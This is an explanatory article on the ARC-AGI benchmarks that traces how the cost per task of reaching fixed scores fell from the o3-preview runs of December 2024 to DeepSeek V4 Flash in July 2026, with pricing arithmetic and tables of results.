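# The falling cost per task on ARC-AGI and other hard reasoning benchmarks

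## What do ARC-AGI and a cost-versus-score chart measure?

ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) is a series of benchmarks, each a fixed set of puzzles with known answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the series and tests commercial models on it. AI systems did poorly on the puzzles until December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% at a cost of thousands of dollars per puzzle. By July 2026, another model had scored 89% for about two cents per puzzle.

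Those costs differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The meaning of that drop depends on what counts as solving a puzzle and how ARC Prize calculates the cost.

### The puzzles

An ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver, a person or a program, has to work out the rule from these examples and apply it to a new input grid to produce the output. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten colours.

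ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* contains a toy task with two-by-two grids. In one example, the input has a blue cell in the top-left corner and three black cells, and the output is all blue. In another, the bottom-left cell is yellow and the output is all yellow. The remaining example does the same with pink. The test input has a single green cell in the bottom-right corner. The rule "fill the grid with its one colour" fits every example, so the correct answer is four green cells. No example uses green or has its single coloured cell in that corner, so a solver that copies an earlier answer gets the task wrong.

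Real tasks have larger grids and less obvious rules, but the answer must still match in every cell. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, partly because some tasks have more than one sensible interpretation. Solving the puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill from a few examples, rather than how much it has memorised.

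The first version, ARC-AGI-1, did this imperfectly. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry in a 2020 contest solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through huge numbers of candidate programs. This suggests that raw computation could solve about half the benchmark.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but drops the evaluation tasks that those searches could solve. Its tasks tend to combine several rules. In one, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the colour of a shape's outline determines which side the shapes must stack on. AI systems at first did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In May 2025, the released version of o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1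 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Public and hidden tasks

Both versions come in several sets, and a score means little without knowing which set it refers to.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Teaching the format; open for training models |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Open self-testing |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Testing commercial models |
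| Private | 100 | 120 | Final contest scores |

Anyone can download the public tasks with their solutions, so a model may well have been trained on them. The private set can stay secret only if the system being tested runs offline, which the leading commercial models do not. The semi-private set, which dates from mid-2024, is a compromise. ARC Prize sends these hidden tasks to a company's model over the internet. It requires companies not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some leakage over time is possible. Leaderboard scores for commercial models come from this set.

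The ARC-AGI-1 evaluation sets also differ in difficulty. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but 17% of the semi-private ones when ARC Prize reran it, according to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*. A high score on public tasks is therefore weak evidence of a high score on hidden ones. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues divided tasks among the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between them.

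### What people score, and what they cost

Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) collected answers from 1,729 online workers, who averaged much lower scores on the public evaluation tasks, 60.2% within two attempts and 64.2% within three. About ten people tried each of those tasks, and at least one of them succeeded on 98.8% of the tasks. "Human level" on ARC-AGI-1 can therefore mean about 60% or about 98%, depending on which people it refers to. ARC Prize (2025) listed a human average of 64.2% beside two-attempt AI scores. That matches the three-attempt figure, which makes the comparison slightly favorable to people.

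For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested 407 members of the public in person. It lists the human panel at 100%, which means that each task was solved by at least two people, not that any one person solved them all. Across all attempts, participants got 66% of the test grids right.

The price of human labour also varies. LeGris and colleagues paid $10 for five tasks, or $2 each. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives a rate of roughly $5 per ARC-AGI-1 task, based on the organisation's experience of paying people. The in-person participants received $115 to $150 for attending a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. ARC Prize calculated that this came to $17 per task, but guessed that $2 to $5 would be achievable. A system that costs two cents per task is cheaper than people at any of these rates, but whether a system that costs $10 per task is cheaper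 depends on how the people are recruited.

Estimates of how long a person needs for an ARC-AGI-1 task vary widely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an average of 30 seconds, but the online workers in LeGris and colleagues' study took more than six and a half minutes per attempt on the public evaluation set.

### From tokens to dollars

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work before it answers. On an ARC task, it might propose a rule, check it against the examples, find a mismatch and try another rule. The customer pays for all of that text, even though only the final grid is scored.

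The number of reasoning tokens used on the same task can differ more than a thousandfold between models. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one ARC-AGI-1 task that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version built to reason at greater length, used 138,000.

Users can control part of this spending through reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model write more or less before it answers. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that moving OpenAI's small o4-mini model from low to medium effort doubled its ARC-AGI-1 score, from 21% to 42%. On ARC-AGI-2, the same change raised the score only from 1.6% to 2.3%, while the cost per task rose from 5 cents to 23 cents.

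A system can also spend more by drawing several samples, each a complete run of the model, reasoning included. It can draw many in parallel and combine them, for instance by submitting the grid that most samples agree on. Samples don't count toward the two attempts that the benchmark's rules allow, so a system may draw a thousand samples and still submit only two grids.

Cost per task follows from simple arithmetic:

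cost per task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ number of tasks

The token counts cover the whole run, and the prices come from a configuration file for each model. An example in ARC Prize's *Testing systems with ARC-AGI* (2024), the documentation for its test code, lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At those rates, an attempt with 6,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs 3 cents for input and 15 cents for output, so a task with two such attempts costs 36 cents.

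Cost per task is averaged over all tasks, solved or not, so a model that fails quickly looks cheap. ARC Prize calculates cost from public list prices, not from what the computation costs the provider. If a company halves its prices, its cost per task also halves, even though the model does the same work.

### Why the leaderboard counts money

ARC Prize began requiring its results to include cost when it tested the o3 preview, because the same model could run on very different budgets. In March 2025 it extended the rule to all ARC-AGI reporting. Its reasons were partly philosophical. ARC Prize argued that unlimited brute-force search would eventually solve the puzzles, and it does not regard that as intelligence. It chose money as the measure because money allows the most direct comparison between machines and people.

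Cost also matters whatever one's view of intelligence, because developers can usually raise a score by paying for higher effort and more samples. A high score reported without its cost may therefore reflect a better model or just more spending. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* says, "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science." Cost is still a rough proxy, since it depends on both computation and pricing decisions, and ARC Prize itself called it a starting point.

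The $10,000 cap on a leaderboard run has a similar origin. When ARC Prize opened its public leaderboard in 2024, it lifted the contest's limits on computation but kept a limit on spending, having noted that anyone with a data centre could solve the puzzles by exhaustive search. The current cap works out at $100 per task on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and about $83 on the 120 of ARC-AGI-2. The preview run that scored 87.5% cost far more, so it did not qualify. ARC Prize still publishes some results above the limit. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for example, reports a $26,000 run on a newer, interactive version of the benchmark.

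Some smaller rules affect how far one can trust a score. The leaderboard counts missing answers as wrong, which can lower a score sharply. In April 2025, o3 at high effort returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right, which would have been a score of about 30% under this rule. ARC Prize left that result off the leaderboard. It also reports a single run rather than an average of several. If one treats the 100 semi-private tasks as a random sample of all such tasks, a score near 88% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the gap between 87.5% and 89% is too small to show that one system is better.

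### Reading the chart

The leaderboard's main chart plots cost per task along the bottom and score up the side. The cost axis is logarithmic, so the distance from 10 cents to $1 is the same as from $1 to $10. On an ordinary axis running to $100, every system that costs less than $1 per task would sit in the leftmost 1% of the chart.

Take three invented systems.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
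|---|---|---|
| Ash | 60% | $0.10 |
| Birch | 85% | $2.00 |
| Cedar | 80% | $5.00 |

Birch scores higher than Cedar and costs less, so these two measures give no reason to use Cedar. Ash scores lowest but also costs least. Ash and Birch therefore make up the cost-versus-score frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both counts. Real cases like Cedar's are common. In mid-2025, ARC Prize listed o3 at high effort with 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.50 per task, and the supposedly stronger o3-pro with 59.3% for $4.16.

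The fixed-score cost is the lowest cost per task at which any system reaches a given score. It is $2.00 for 80%, because Birch reaches that score more cheaply than Cedar, and 10 cents for 60%. There is no fixed-score cost for 90% yet because no system has reached it. If a new system, Dogwood, scores 82% for 20 cents a year later, the fixed-score cost of 80% will have fallen tenfold, while the cost of 85% will not have changed. Any claim about how fast costs are falling therefore depends on the score one picks.

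ARC Prize cannot test every system, so the lowest cost on its leaderboard for a given score is an upper limit on the lowest possible cost. Someone may already have a cheaper way to reach that score.

Lines join many of the dots on the real chart. Each line connects one model's results at different reasoning-effort settings. It is an inference scaling curve, which shows how a model's score changes with the money or computation spent on each task. The curves typically flatten as effort rises. Even a straight line on this chart means steeply rising costs. If every tenfold increase in spending adds ten percentage points, going from 60% to 80% multiplies the cost per task by a hundred.

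### Other benchmarks

The same arithmetic works for any benchmark with a score and a token bill. Four others matter for comparison:

- GPQA Diamond consists of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists at graduate level.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a 15-question contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
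- FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, many of them at research level and most of them unpublished, with answers that a computer can check.
- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, for which the system must write code that passes the project's tests.

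## What did the o3 preview runs of December 2024 cost?

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in December 2024, so it never had a price. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the price of another OpenAI model. The token counts have stayed the same, but ARC Prize has since changed its choice of model twice, so estimates for the run that scored 87.5% range from about $3,000 to more than $30,000 per task.

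### Six samples or 1,024

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3-preview on the 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at two settings, which differed in the number of samples per task.

| | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens, all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 55,800 | about 55,700 |
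| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

Dividing each run's total tokens by its number of tasks and samples gives almost the same number of tokens per sample for both runs. The expensive run used more tokens because the model produced about 170 times as many samples, not because it thought for longer on each one. The time per task rose only about tenfold, so many of the samples must have run in parallel.

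The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) calculated that the larger run produced about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica. Ord's ten-year-old child could solve such puzzles in about four minutes.

The extra text raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, or roughly five points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, fitted a line to the published costs and scores of many ARC systems and found about 15 points per tenfold increase in cost. Their line should be steeper than the curve for one model run repeatedly, because it compares different systems and some are better than others, but repetition was still an inefficient way to raise the score.

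ARC Prize's table calls the 6-sample run "high efficiency" and the 1,024-sample run "low efficiency", while most press coverage calls them o3 low and o3 high. Both pairs of names refer to the number of samples, not to reasoning effort. ARC Prize later explained that OpenAI had told it to set a separate sample parameter alongside the effort setting. The "o3 (high)" on ARC Prize's 2025 lists is the released o3 at high effort, which is a different model from the December 2024 preview.

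ARC Prize also ran o3-preview on the 400 public evaluation tasks, but these runs are weaker evidence than the semi-private ones, and their token and sample counts are less consistent. The smaller run used 111 million tokens and scored 82.8%, while the larger one used 9.5 billion and scored 91.5%. ARC Prize lists 1,024 samples for the larger run, as it does for the semi-private set, but that run used only 86 times as many tokens as the smaller one. If the samples were equally long in both runs, 9.5 billion tokens would cover about 513 samples per task, very close to half of 1,024. Perhaps OpenAI halved the sample count for the public set, but ARC Prize gives no explanation.

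### Three borrowed prices

The smaller public run cost $6,677, according to ARC Prize's original table. It used 111 million tokens, which works out to $60 per million. That was OpenAI's price for output from o1, its best reasoning model on sale when ARC Prize ran the tests. ARC Prize gave no dollar figure for the larger runs, saying OpenAI had not settled the pricing. At $60 per million tokens, the 1,024-sample run would have cost $342,000, or $3,420 per task.

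On 24 March 2025 ARC Prize began estimating o3-preview's cost from the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1 that cost about $600 per million output tokens. Knoop told TechCrunch, in a report that BusinessGhana reprinted, that o1-pro was "a closer comparison of true o3 cost" because of the amount of computation o3-preview used at test time. The change raised the estimate for the 1,024-sample run tenfold, to about $34,200 per task.

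OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro* (edwinarbus, 2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists its price as $20 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, 87% less than o1-pro. ARC Prize adopted the $80 rate on 10 December 2025, and the estimate fell to $4,560.

For comparison, the preview runs could also be priced at the rates for the released o3. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for that model until June 2025, then cut those prices to $2 and $8. OpenAI said the model was exactly the same and attributed the cut to improvements in the software that serves it. ARC Prize has not applied either set of prices to the preview runs.

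| Price applied | Per million output tokens | 6 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (ARC Prize, December 2024) | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro (ARC Prize, March 2025) | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro (ARC Prize, December 2025) | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |
| Released o3 at launch | $40 | $13 | $2,280 |
| Released o3 after the cut | $8 | $2.70 | $456 |

The same 57 million tokens therefore cost anything from $456 to $34,200.

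The released o3's price may be a poor guide to what the preview runs cost. ARC Prize reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had confirmed the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview, tuned for chat and products and with less computation available at test time. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview, but not the released model, directly on ARC tasks.

But the pro prices could overstate the cost. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), a newsletter post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cites a report that o1-pro writes several responses in parallel and picks the most common answer. If so, its high price per token may cover samples whose tokens aren't billed to the customer. The 5.7 billion tokens of the preview run already include every sample, so applying a pro price to them could charge for the sampling twice. This depends on how OpenAI counts tokens for its pro models, but if the sampling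 is charged twice, the ordinary o1 price is the better proxy.

ARC Prize's current table also mixes two of the prices. It still lists the 6-sample public run at $66,772, or $167 per task. That is exactly ten times the original figure, so it is left over from the o1-pro period. At $80 per million tokens, the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task. The table therefore makes the public tasks look six times as expensive as the semi-private ones, even though the public tasks used fewer tokens each. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also still mention o1-pro pricing as the basis of an ARC-AGI-2 estimate.

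Whether the 75.7% score was eligible for the leaderboard depends on which price is used. The rule at the time, as Interconnects quotes it, allowed $10,000 for the 400 public and 100 semi-private tasks combined. The two 6-sample runs together cost about $8,700 at o1's price, which is within the limit, but about $11,600 at o3-pro's price and about $87,000 at o1-pro's. ARC Prize kept the score on its chart throughout.

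### Where the circulating figures come from

Because ARC Prize withheld the dollar cost of the larger run, early commentators estimated it, often from the run's position on a logarithmic chart. Futurism put it at "well over $1,000" per task, and Interconnects, rounding up by eye, at about $5,000. Sherwood News later reported ARC Prize's first estimate as about $3,400, which almost exactly matches the o1 price.

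In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (January 2025), Ord used a figure of about $3,000 per task and compared it with the $3 for which an untrained person would do the same task. He assumed that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would together cut costs about fourfold a year, so closing the thousandfold gap would take about five years. It took less than two. The model that scored 89% in July 2026 cost less than 3 cents per task.

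The $30,000 figure dates from the switch to o1-pro. Both Ord and TechCrunch rounded the tenfold increase to a rise from $3,000 to $30,000. Ord remarked that people had told him the price would quickly come down, but it had gone up instead. Only the estimate had risen, with no change in the cost of running any model.

Chollet and colleagues' paper on ARC-AGI-2 gives $200 per task for the smaller run and $20,000 for the larger. The $200 matches o1-pro's price, but the $20,000 fits none of the three prices and would need one of about $350 per million tokens. It also makes the larger run 100 times as expensive as the smaller one, although it used 170 times as many tokens. The $20,000 looks like loose rounding and is best not used.

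Willison's December 2024 estimate for the larger public run was also wrong, because ARC Prize had announced the wrong ratio of computation between the two runs. He multiplied ARC Prize's $6,677 for the smaller run by the announced ratio, 172, and got about $1.15 million. The larger run used only 86 times as many tokens, so its cost at the o1 price was about $570,000.

In *GPT-5.2*, Willison (2025) quotes a December 2025 ARC Prize announcement that GPT-5.2 Pro, a later OpenAI model, had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize compared this with an estimated $4,500 per task for o3-preview a year earlier and called it an efficiency improvement of about 390 times. The improvement would be about 290 times if o3-preview were priced at o1's rates, and about 2,900 times at o1-pro's rates, which ARC Prize was still using until the week of the announcement.

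Vahdati and colleagues object to the 390-fold fall for another reason. They argue that it mostly reflects fewer parallel samples and cheaper tokens rather than a large gain in reasoning efficiency. They are right that starting from the 1,024-sample run makes the fall look larger. Measured from the 6-sample run at $27, the cost fell only by a factor of 2.3. But fewer samples cannot be the whole explanation. o3-preview scored almost 12 points lower with six samples than with 1,024, while GPT-5.2 Pro scored nearly 15 points higher than that 6-sample run at less than half the cost.

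The changing price also affected how o3-preview compared with o1. Ord had pointed out in January that nobody had tested the two at the same cost, so the chart could not show how much of the gain came from a better model. After the March repricing, he found o3 barely above the trend of the o1 models and said he was less impressed than before. The December repricing moved the preview most of the way back to its original place on the chart, which removes much of the support for that judgement. His January objection still holds because it did not depend on the price.

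### What the tokens were for

On the day of the announcement, Chollet offered an explanation for why o3 used tens of millions of tokens per puzzle. He described an ordinary language model as a store of small programs learned from human text. Given a prompt, it runs the one that fits best. That works for familiar problems, but a new puzzle needs a new program, built from pieces of the old ones.

Chollet proposed that o3 builds such programs in words. Each program would be a chain of thought, the model's written reasoning, and o3 would search many possible chains for one that solves the task. He compared this to the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which explores branching sequences of moves and focuses on the promising ones. A second model would presumably judge the chains and guide the search. If he is right, the run was expensive because o3 had to explore an enormous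 number of chains, many of which it abandoned.

All of this was conjecture, and Chollet said so: "we can only speculate about the exact specifics of how o3 works."

The two main explanations of how o3-preview worked suggest different ways to lower the cost. If solving a hard puzzle takes a guided search through millions of tokens, cheaper solutions need a better search. If o3-preview instead wrote 1,024 separate answers and took a vote, most of the money went on repetition, which a model that is right more often on a single try can do without.

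The token counts suggest a majority vote rather than tree search. Lambert first divided his $5,000 by o1's price and got about 80 million tokens per answer, far more than a model could write in one go. He noted that numbers like this had prompted the speculation about search. But split among 1,024 samples, the total came to about 78,000 tokens each, or about 55,000 using ARC Prize's token count, which a single model can write in one go. Lambert concluded that there was no evidence for tree search beyond hearsay. He thought a majority vote was likely, partly because OpenAI had already published o1 results that used a vote over 64 samples.

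OpenAI's own descriptions support the same conclusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese called the o-series models "just" large language models with reinforcement learning added. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. McAleese's description also fits poorly with Chollet's suggestion that o3 depended on chains of thought written and labelled by human experts.

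A kind of search could still happen inside each sample. In 56,000 tokens, a model can propose a rule, find that it fails and go back to an earlier idea without a separate program to guide it. Chollet's later account is closer to this. In their report on the 2025 contest, he and his colleagues still treat a chain of thought as a program in natural language, but they stress refinement, in which the model checks and corrects its own work as it writes. They quote examples of this from other companies' models. OpenAI has not confirmed that o3-preview used either the vote or the tree search, and ARC Prize acknowledged in mid-2025 that outsiders could not be sure which methods each lab used.

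### Choosing a baseline

Token counts are the safest starting point for estimating the cost because they don't depend on prices. In December 2024, o3-preview scored 75.7% using 335,000 tokens per task across 6 samples, and 87.5% using 57 million tokens per task across 1,024 samples.

Any dollar figure for these runs needs to come with the token price used to calculate it. The o1 rate is the natural choice for estimating what the tokens would have cost at the time, and it gives about $3,400 per task for the higher score. The figure for comparison with ARC Prize's own claims since December 2025 is $4,560. Compared with a model that costs two cents per task, these figures give a fall of about 170,000-fold and 230,000-fold. The o1-pro price would give a fall of 1.7 million-fold, but there is little reason to use that price because ARC Prize no longer uses it.

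The starting cost depends even more on the score than on the rate used to price the run. The 6-sample run, which scored 75.7%, cost only $20 to $27 per task at the o1 and o3-pro rates. A fall that starts in the thousands of dollars therefore applies only to scores above 75.7%. The starting cost for a score of 75% was more than a hundred times lower.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one. They work for comparing the two preview runs, which used the same model. They are less reliable for comparing o3-preview with a later model, because OpenAI has not published o3-preview's size. Lambert guessed that its underlying model was two to five times as large as o1's.

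## How far has the cost of an ARC-AGI score fallen since then?

DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 31 July 2026, scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at 2 cents per task. By ARC Prize's current estimate, o3-preview's 1,024-sample run cost about 228,000 times as much per task and scored slightly lower. The 6-sample run cost about 1,300 times as much and scored 13 percentage points lower.

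The rate of decline depends on the chosen score and starting run. Model costs during the 19 months in between are also useful to know, because most of the drop came in a few large steps.

### Results on ARC-AGI-1

The table gives semi-private scores for general-purpose models. The April 2025 rows come from ARC Prize's test of the released o3, and the June rows come from its survey of reasoning models. The main sources for 2026 are ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The o3-preview costs use the o3-pro token price, as ARC Prize now does. A dash means the source gives no cost.

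| Date | Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 |
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Apr 2025 | o3, low effort | 41% | – |
| Apr 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | – |
| Jun 2025 | Grok 3 Mini, low effort | 16.5% | $0.01 |
| Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | $0.04 |
| Jun 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | $0.37 |
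| Jun 2025 | o4-mini, high effort | 58.7% | $0.41 |
| Jun 2025 | o3, high effort | 60.8% | $0.50 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 91.5% | $0.91 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 92.0% | $1.04 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, max effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |
| Jul 2026 | Inkling | 79.5% | $0.30 |
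| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5, max effort | 97.5% | – |
| Jul 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max effort | 89.0% | $0.02 |

After o3-preview, scores fell before rising again. The best model on sale in the June 2025 survey scored 60.8%, about 15 points below o3-preview's cheaper run, so no model on sale in the survey could provide a 75% score at any price.

The April 2025 test gives o3's cost only for ARC-AGI-2, where it was $2.52 per task at medium effort. In the June survey, reasoning models cost about half to three-quarters as much per task on ARC-AGI-1 as on ARC-AGI-2. If that ratio also held in April, o3's 53% score on ARC-AGI-1 would have cost about $1.20 to $1.90 per task. Two months later, o3 at high effort scored 60.8% for 50 cents per task.

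OpenAI's 80% price cut for o3 probably explains most of that drop. At the new price, the medium-effort run on ARC-AGI-2 would have cost about 50 cents instead of $2.52. The June survey lists high effort at 83 cents, about what the same model would probably cost if it wrote somewhat more.

The table is far from complete. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* preserves the labels from the leaderboard chart of 19 March 2026, but not the scores or costs. The chart had about 120 entries, including GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the ordinary version of GPT-5.2. Some of these models may have reached 75% or 85% for less than the models in the table did. The table therefore gives only an upper limit on the cost of reaching a fixed score, especially between June 2025 and June 2026.

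### Results on ARC-AGI-2

The earliest ARC-AGI-2 scores are near zero. The December 2025 costs come from ARC Prize's review of that year's contest. One of them is for a system from the startup Poetiq, which ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a program that refines its answers, while the other entries are for models alone. The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scores are from a compilation by IntuitionLabs, and the scores from February to April 2026 are from the tracking site AI Stats.

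| Date | Model and setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini, low effort | 1.6% | $0.05 |
| Apr 2025 | o3, low effort | 1.9% | $1.22 |
| Apr 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| Jun 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.9% | $0.49 |
| Jun 2025 | o3, high effort | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| Jun 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | – |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
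| Dec 2025 | Poetiq, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | – |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | – |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | – |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | – |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, high effort | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5, max effort | 90.4% | – |
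| Jul 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, max effort | 61.4% | $0.04 |

The AI Stats scores are not all reliable. The site lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, at 90%, which cannot be right because the best model in ARC Prize's survey four months later scored 8.6%. Another tracking site, There's An AI For That, also lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0%.

For the first year, the main change on ARC-AGI-2 was higher scores at about $2 per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% at $1.93 per task, Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20, and Opus 4.8 on medium effort scored 71.7% at $2.39. The cost per task of the best Claude model rose slightly between June 2025 and June 2026.

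DeepSeek V4 Flash then scored 61.4% at a cost of 4 cents per task. Two months earlier, Opus 4.8 at low effort had scored within a point of that, but it cost $1.68 per task, 42 times as much. On 120 tasks, a score near 62% has a standard error of about four and a half percentage points, so there is no meaningful difference between the two scores.

### The cost of a fixed score

Tracking the cost of a few fixed scores over time separates falling costs from rising scores. In the ARC-AGI-1 table below, a model's name marks the date when it set a new low cost for that score.

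| Date | 50% | 75% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | $27 (o3-preview) | $27 (o3-preview) | $4,560 (o3-preview) |
| Jun 2025 | $0.41 (o4-mini) | $27 | $4,560 |
| Dec 2025 | $0.41 | $11.64 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | $11.64 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| 1 Jun 2026 | $0.41 | $0.67 (Opus 4.8) | $0.67 (Opus 4.8) |
| Jul 2026 | $0.30 (Inkling) | $0.30 (Inkling) | $0.67 |
| 31 Jul 2026 | $0.02 (DeepSeek) | $0.02 (DeepSeek) | $0.02 (DeepSeek) |

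The cost of scoring 50% fell by a factor of 66 in the first six months, then barely changed for a year until DeepSeek cut it again. The cost of scoring 85% stayed in the thousands of dollars until GPT-5.2 Pro cut it by a factor of about 390. Opus 4.8 lowered it by another factor of 17, and DeepSeek V4 Flash by a factor of about 34.

The first drop at 50% looks larger than it was. ARC Prize published no o3-preview run with fewer than six samples, so the cheapest entry for December 2024 scored 75.7%, far above 50%. A single sample would have cost about $4.50 at the same token price and may well have been enough to reach 50%. Measured from $4.50, the drop to o4-mini was about elevenfold.

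The cost of a 75% score may also seem to have fallen slowly during 2025 partly because some cost data is missing. Gemini 3 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.2 were on ARC Prize's chart by March 2026, and either could have undercut GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64. The Pro version is an expensive reference point for price. In the June 2025 survey, o3-pro cost eight times as much per task as o3 and scored no higher.

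The ARC-AGI-2 record is shorter because no general-purpose model came near these scores until late 2025.

| Date | 25% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 2025 | not reached | not reached | not reached |
| Dec 2025 | $2.20 (Opus 4.5) | $30 (Poetiq) | not reached |
| 1 Jun 2026 | $1.68 (Opus 4.8) | $1.68 (Opus 4.8) | $1.68 (Opus 4.8) |
| 31 Jul 2026 | $0.04 (DeepSeek) | $0.04 (DeepSeek) | $0.04 (DeepSeek) |

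In under eight months, the cost per task fell 55-fold for a score of 25% and 750-fold for a score of 50%. The 750-fold figure is probably too high. Within a week of Poetiq's verified result, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% without Poetiq's added program. GPT-5.2 probably cost much less than $30 per task, so Poetiq's system may have been the cheapest way to score 50% for only a few days.

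The cost of a 60% score fell 42-fold in the two months between Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already passed 60% in February, so the price history for that score starts earlier, at a cost that could be above or below $1.68.

Every end-of-July figure in both tables comes from the same model at the same setting, partly because ARC Prize gives costs only for that model's maximum effort. The model scored 84.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 46.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort, and 87.0% and 56.0% at high effort. If the lower settings use fewer tokens, as they usually do on these puzzles, scores of 50% and 75% on ARC-AGI-1 already cost less than 2 cents per task.

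### How the starting point sets the rate

Since all three ARC-AGI-1 prices end at 2 cents, any difference between their rates of decline comes from the starting cost and date. A fall over any period converts to a yearly rate as follows:

yearly factor = (starting cost ÷ final cost)^(365 ÷ number of days)

OpenAI announced o3-preview's results on 20 December 2024, 588 days before the DeepSeek result. Over that time, the cost fell from $4,560 to 2 cents, a factor of 228,000, or about 2,100 per year. Starting from the 6-sample run, which cost $26.80 before rounding, it fell by a factor of 1,340, or about 87 per year. On average, the cost halved every 33 days by the first measure and every 57 days by the second.

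Other starting points give very different answers.

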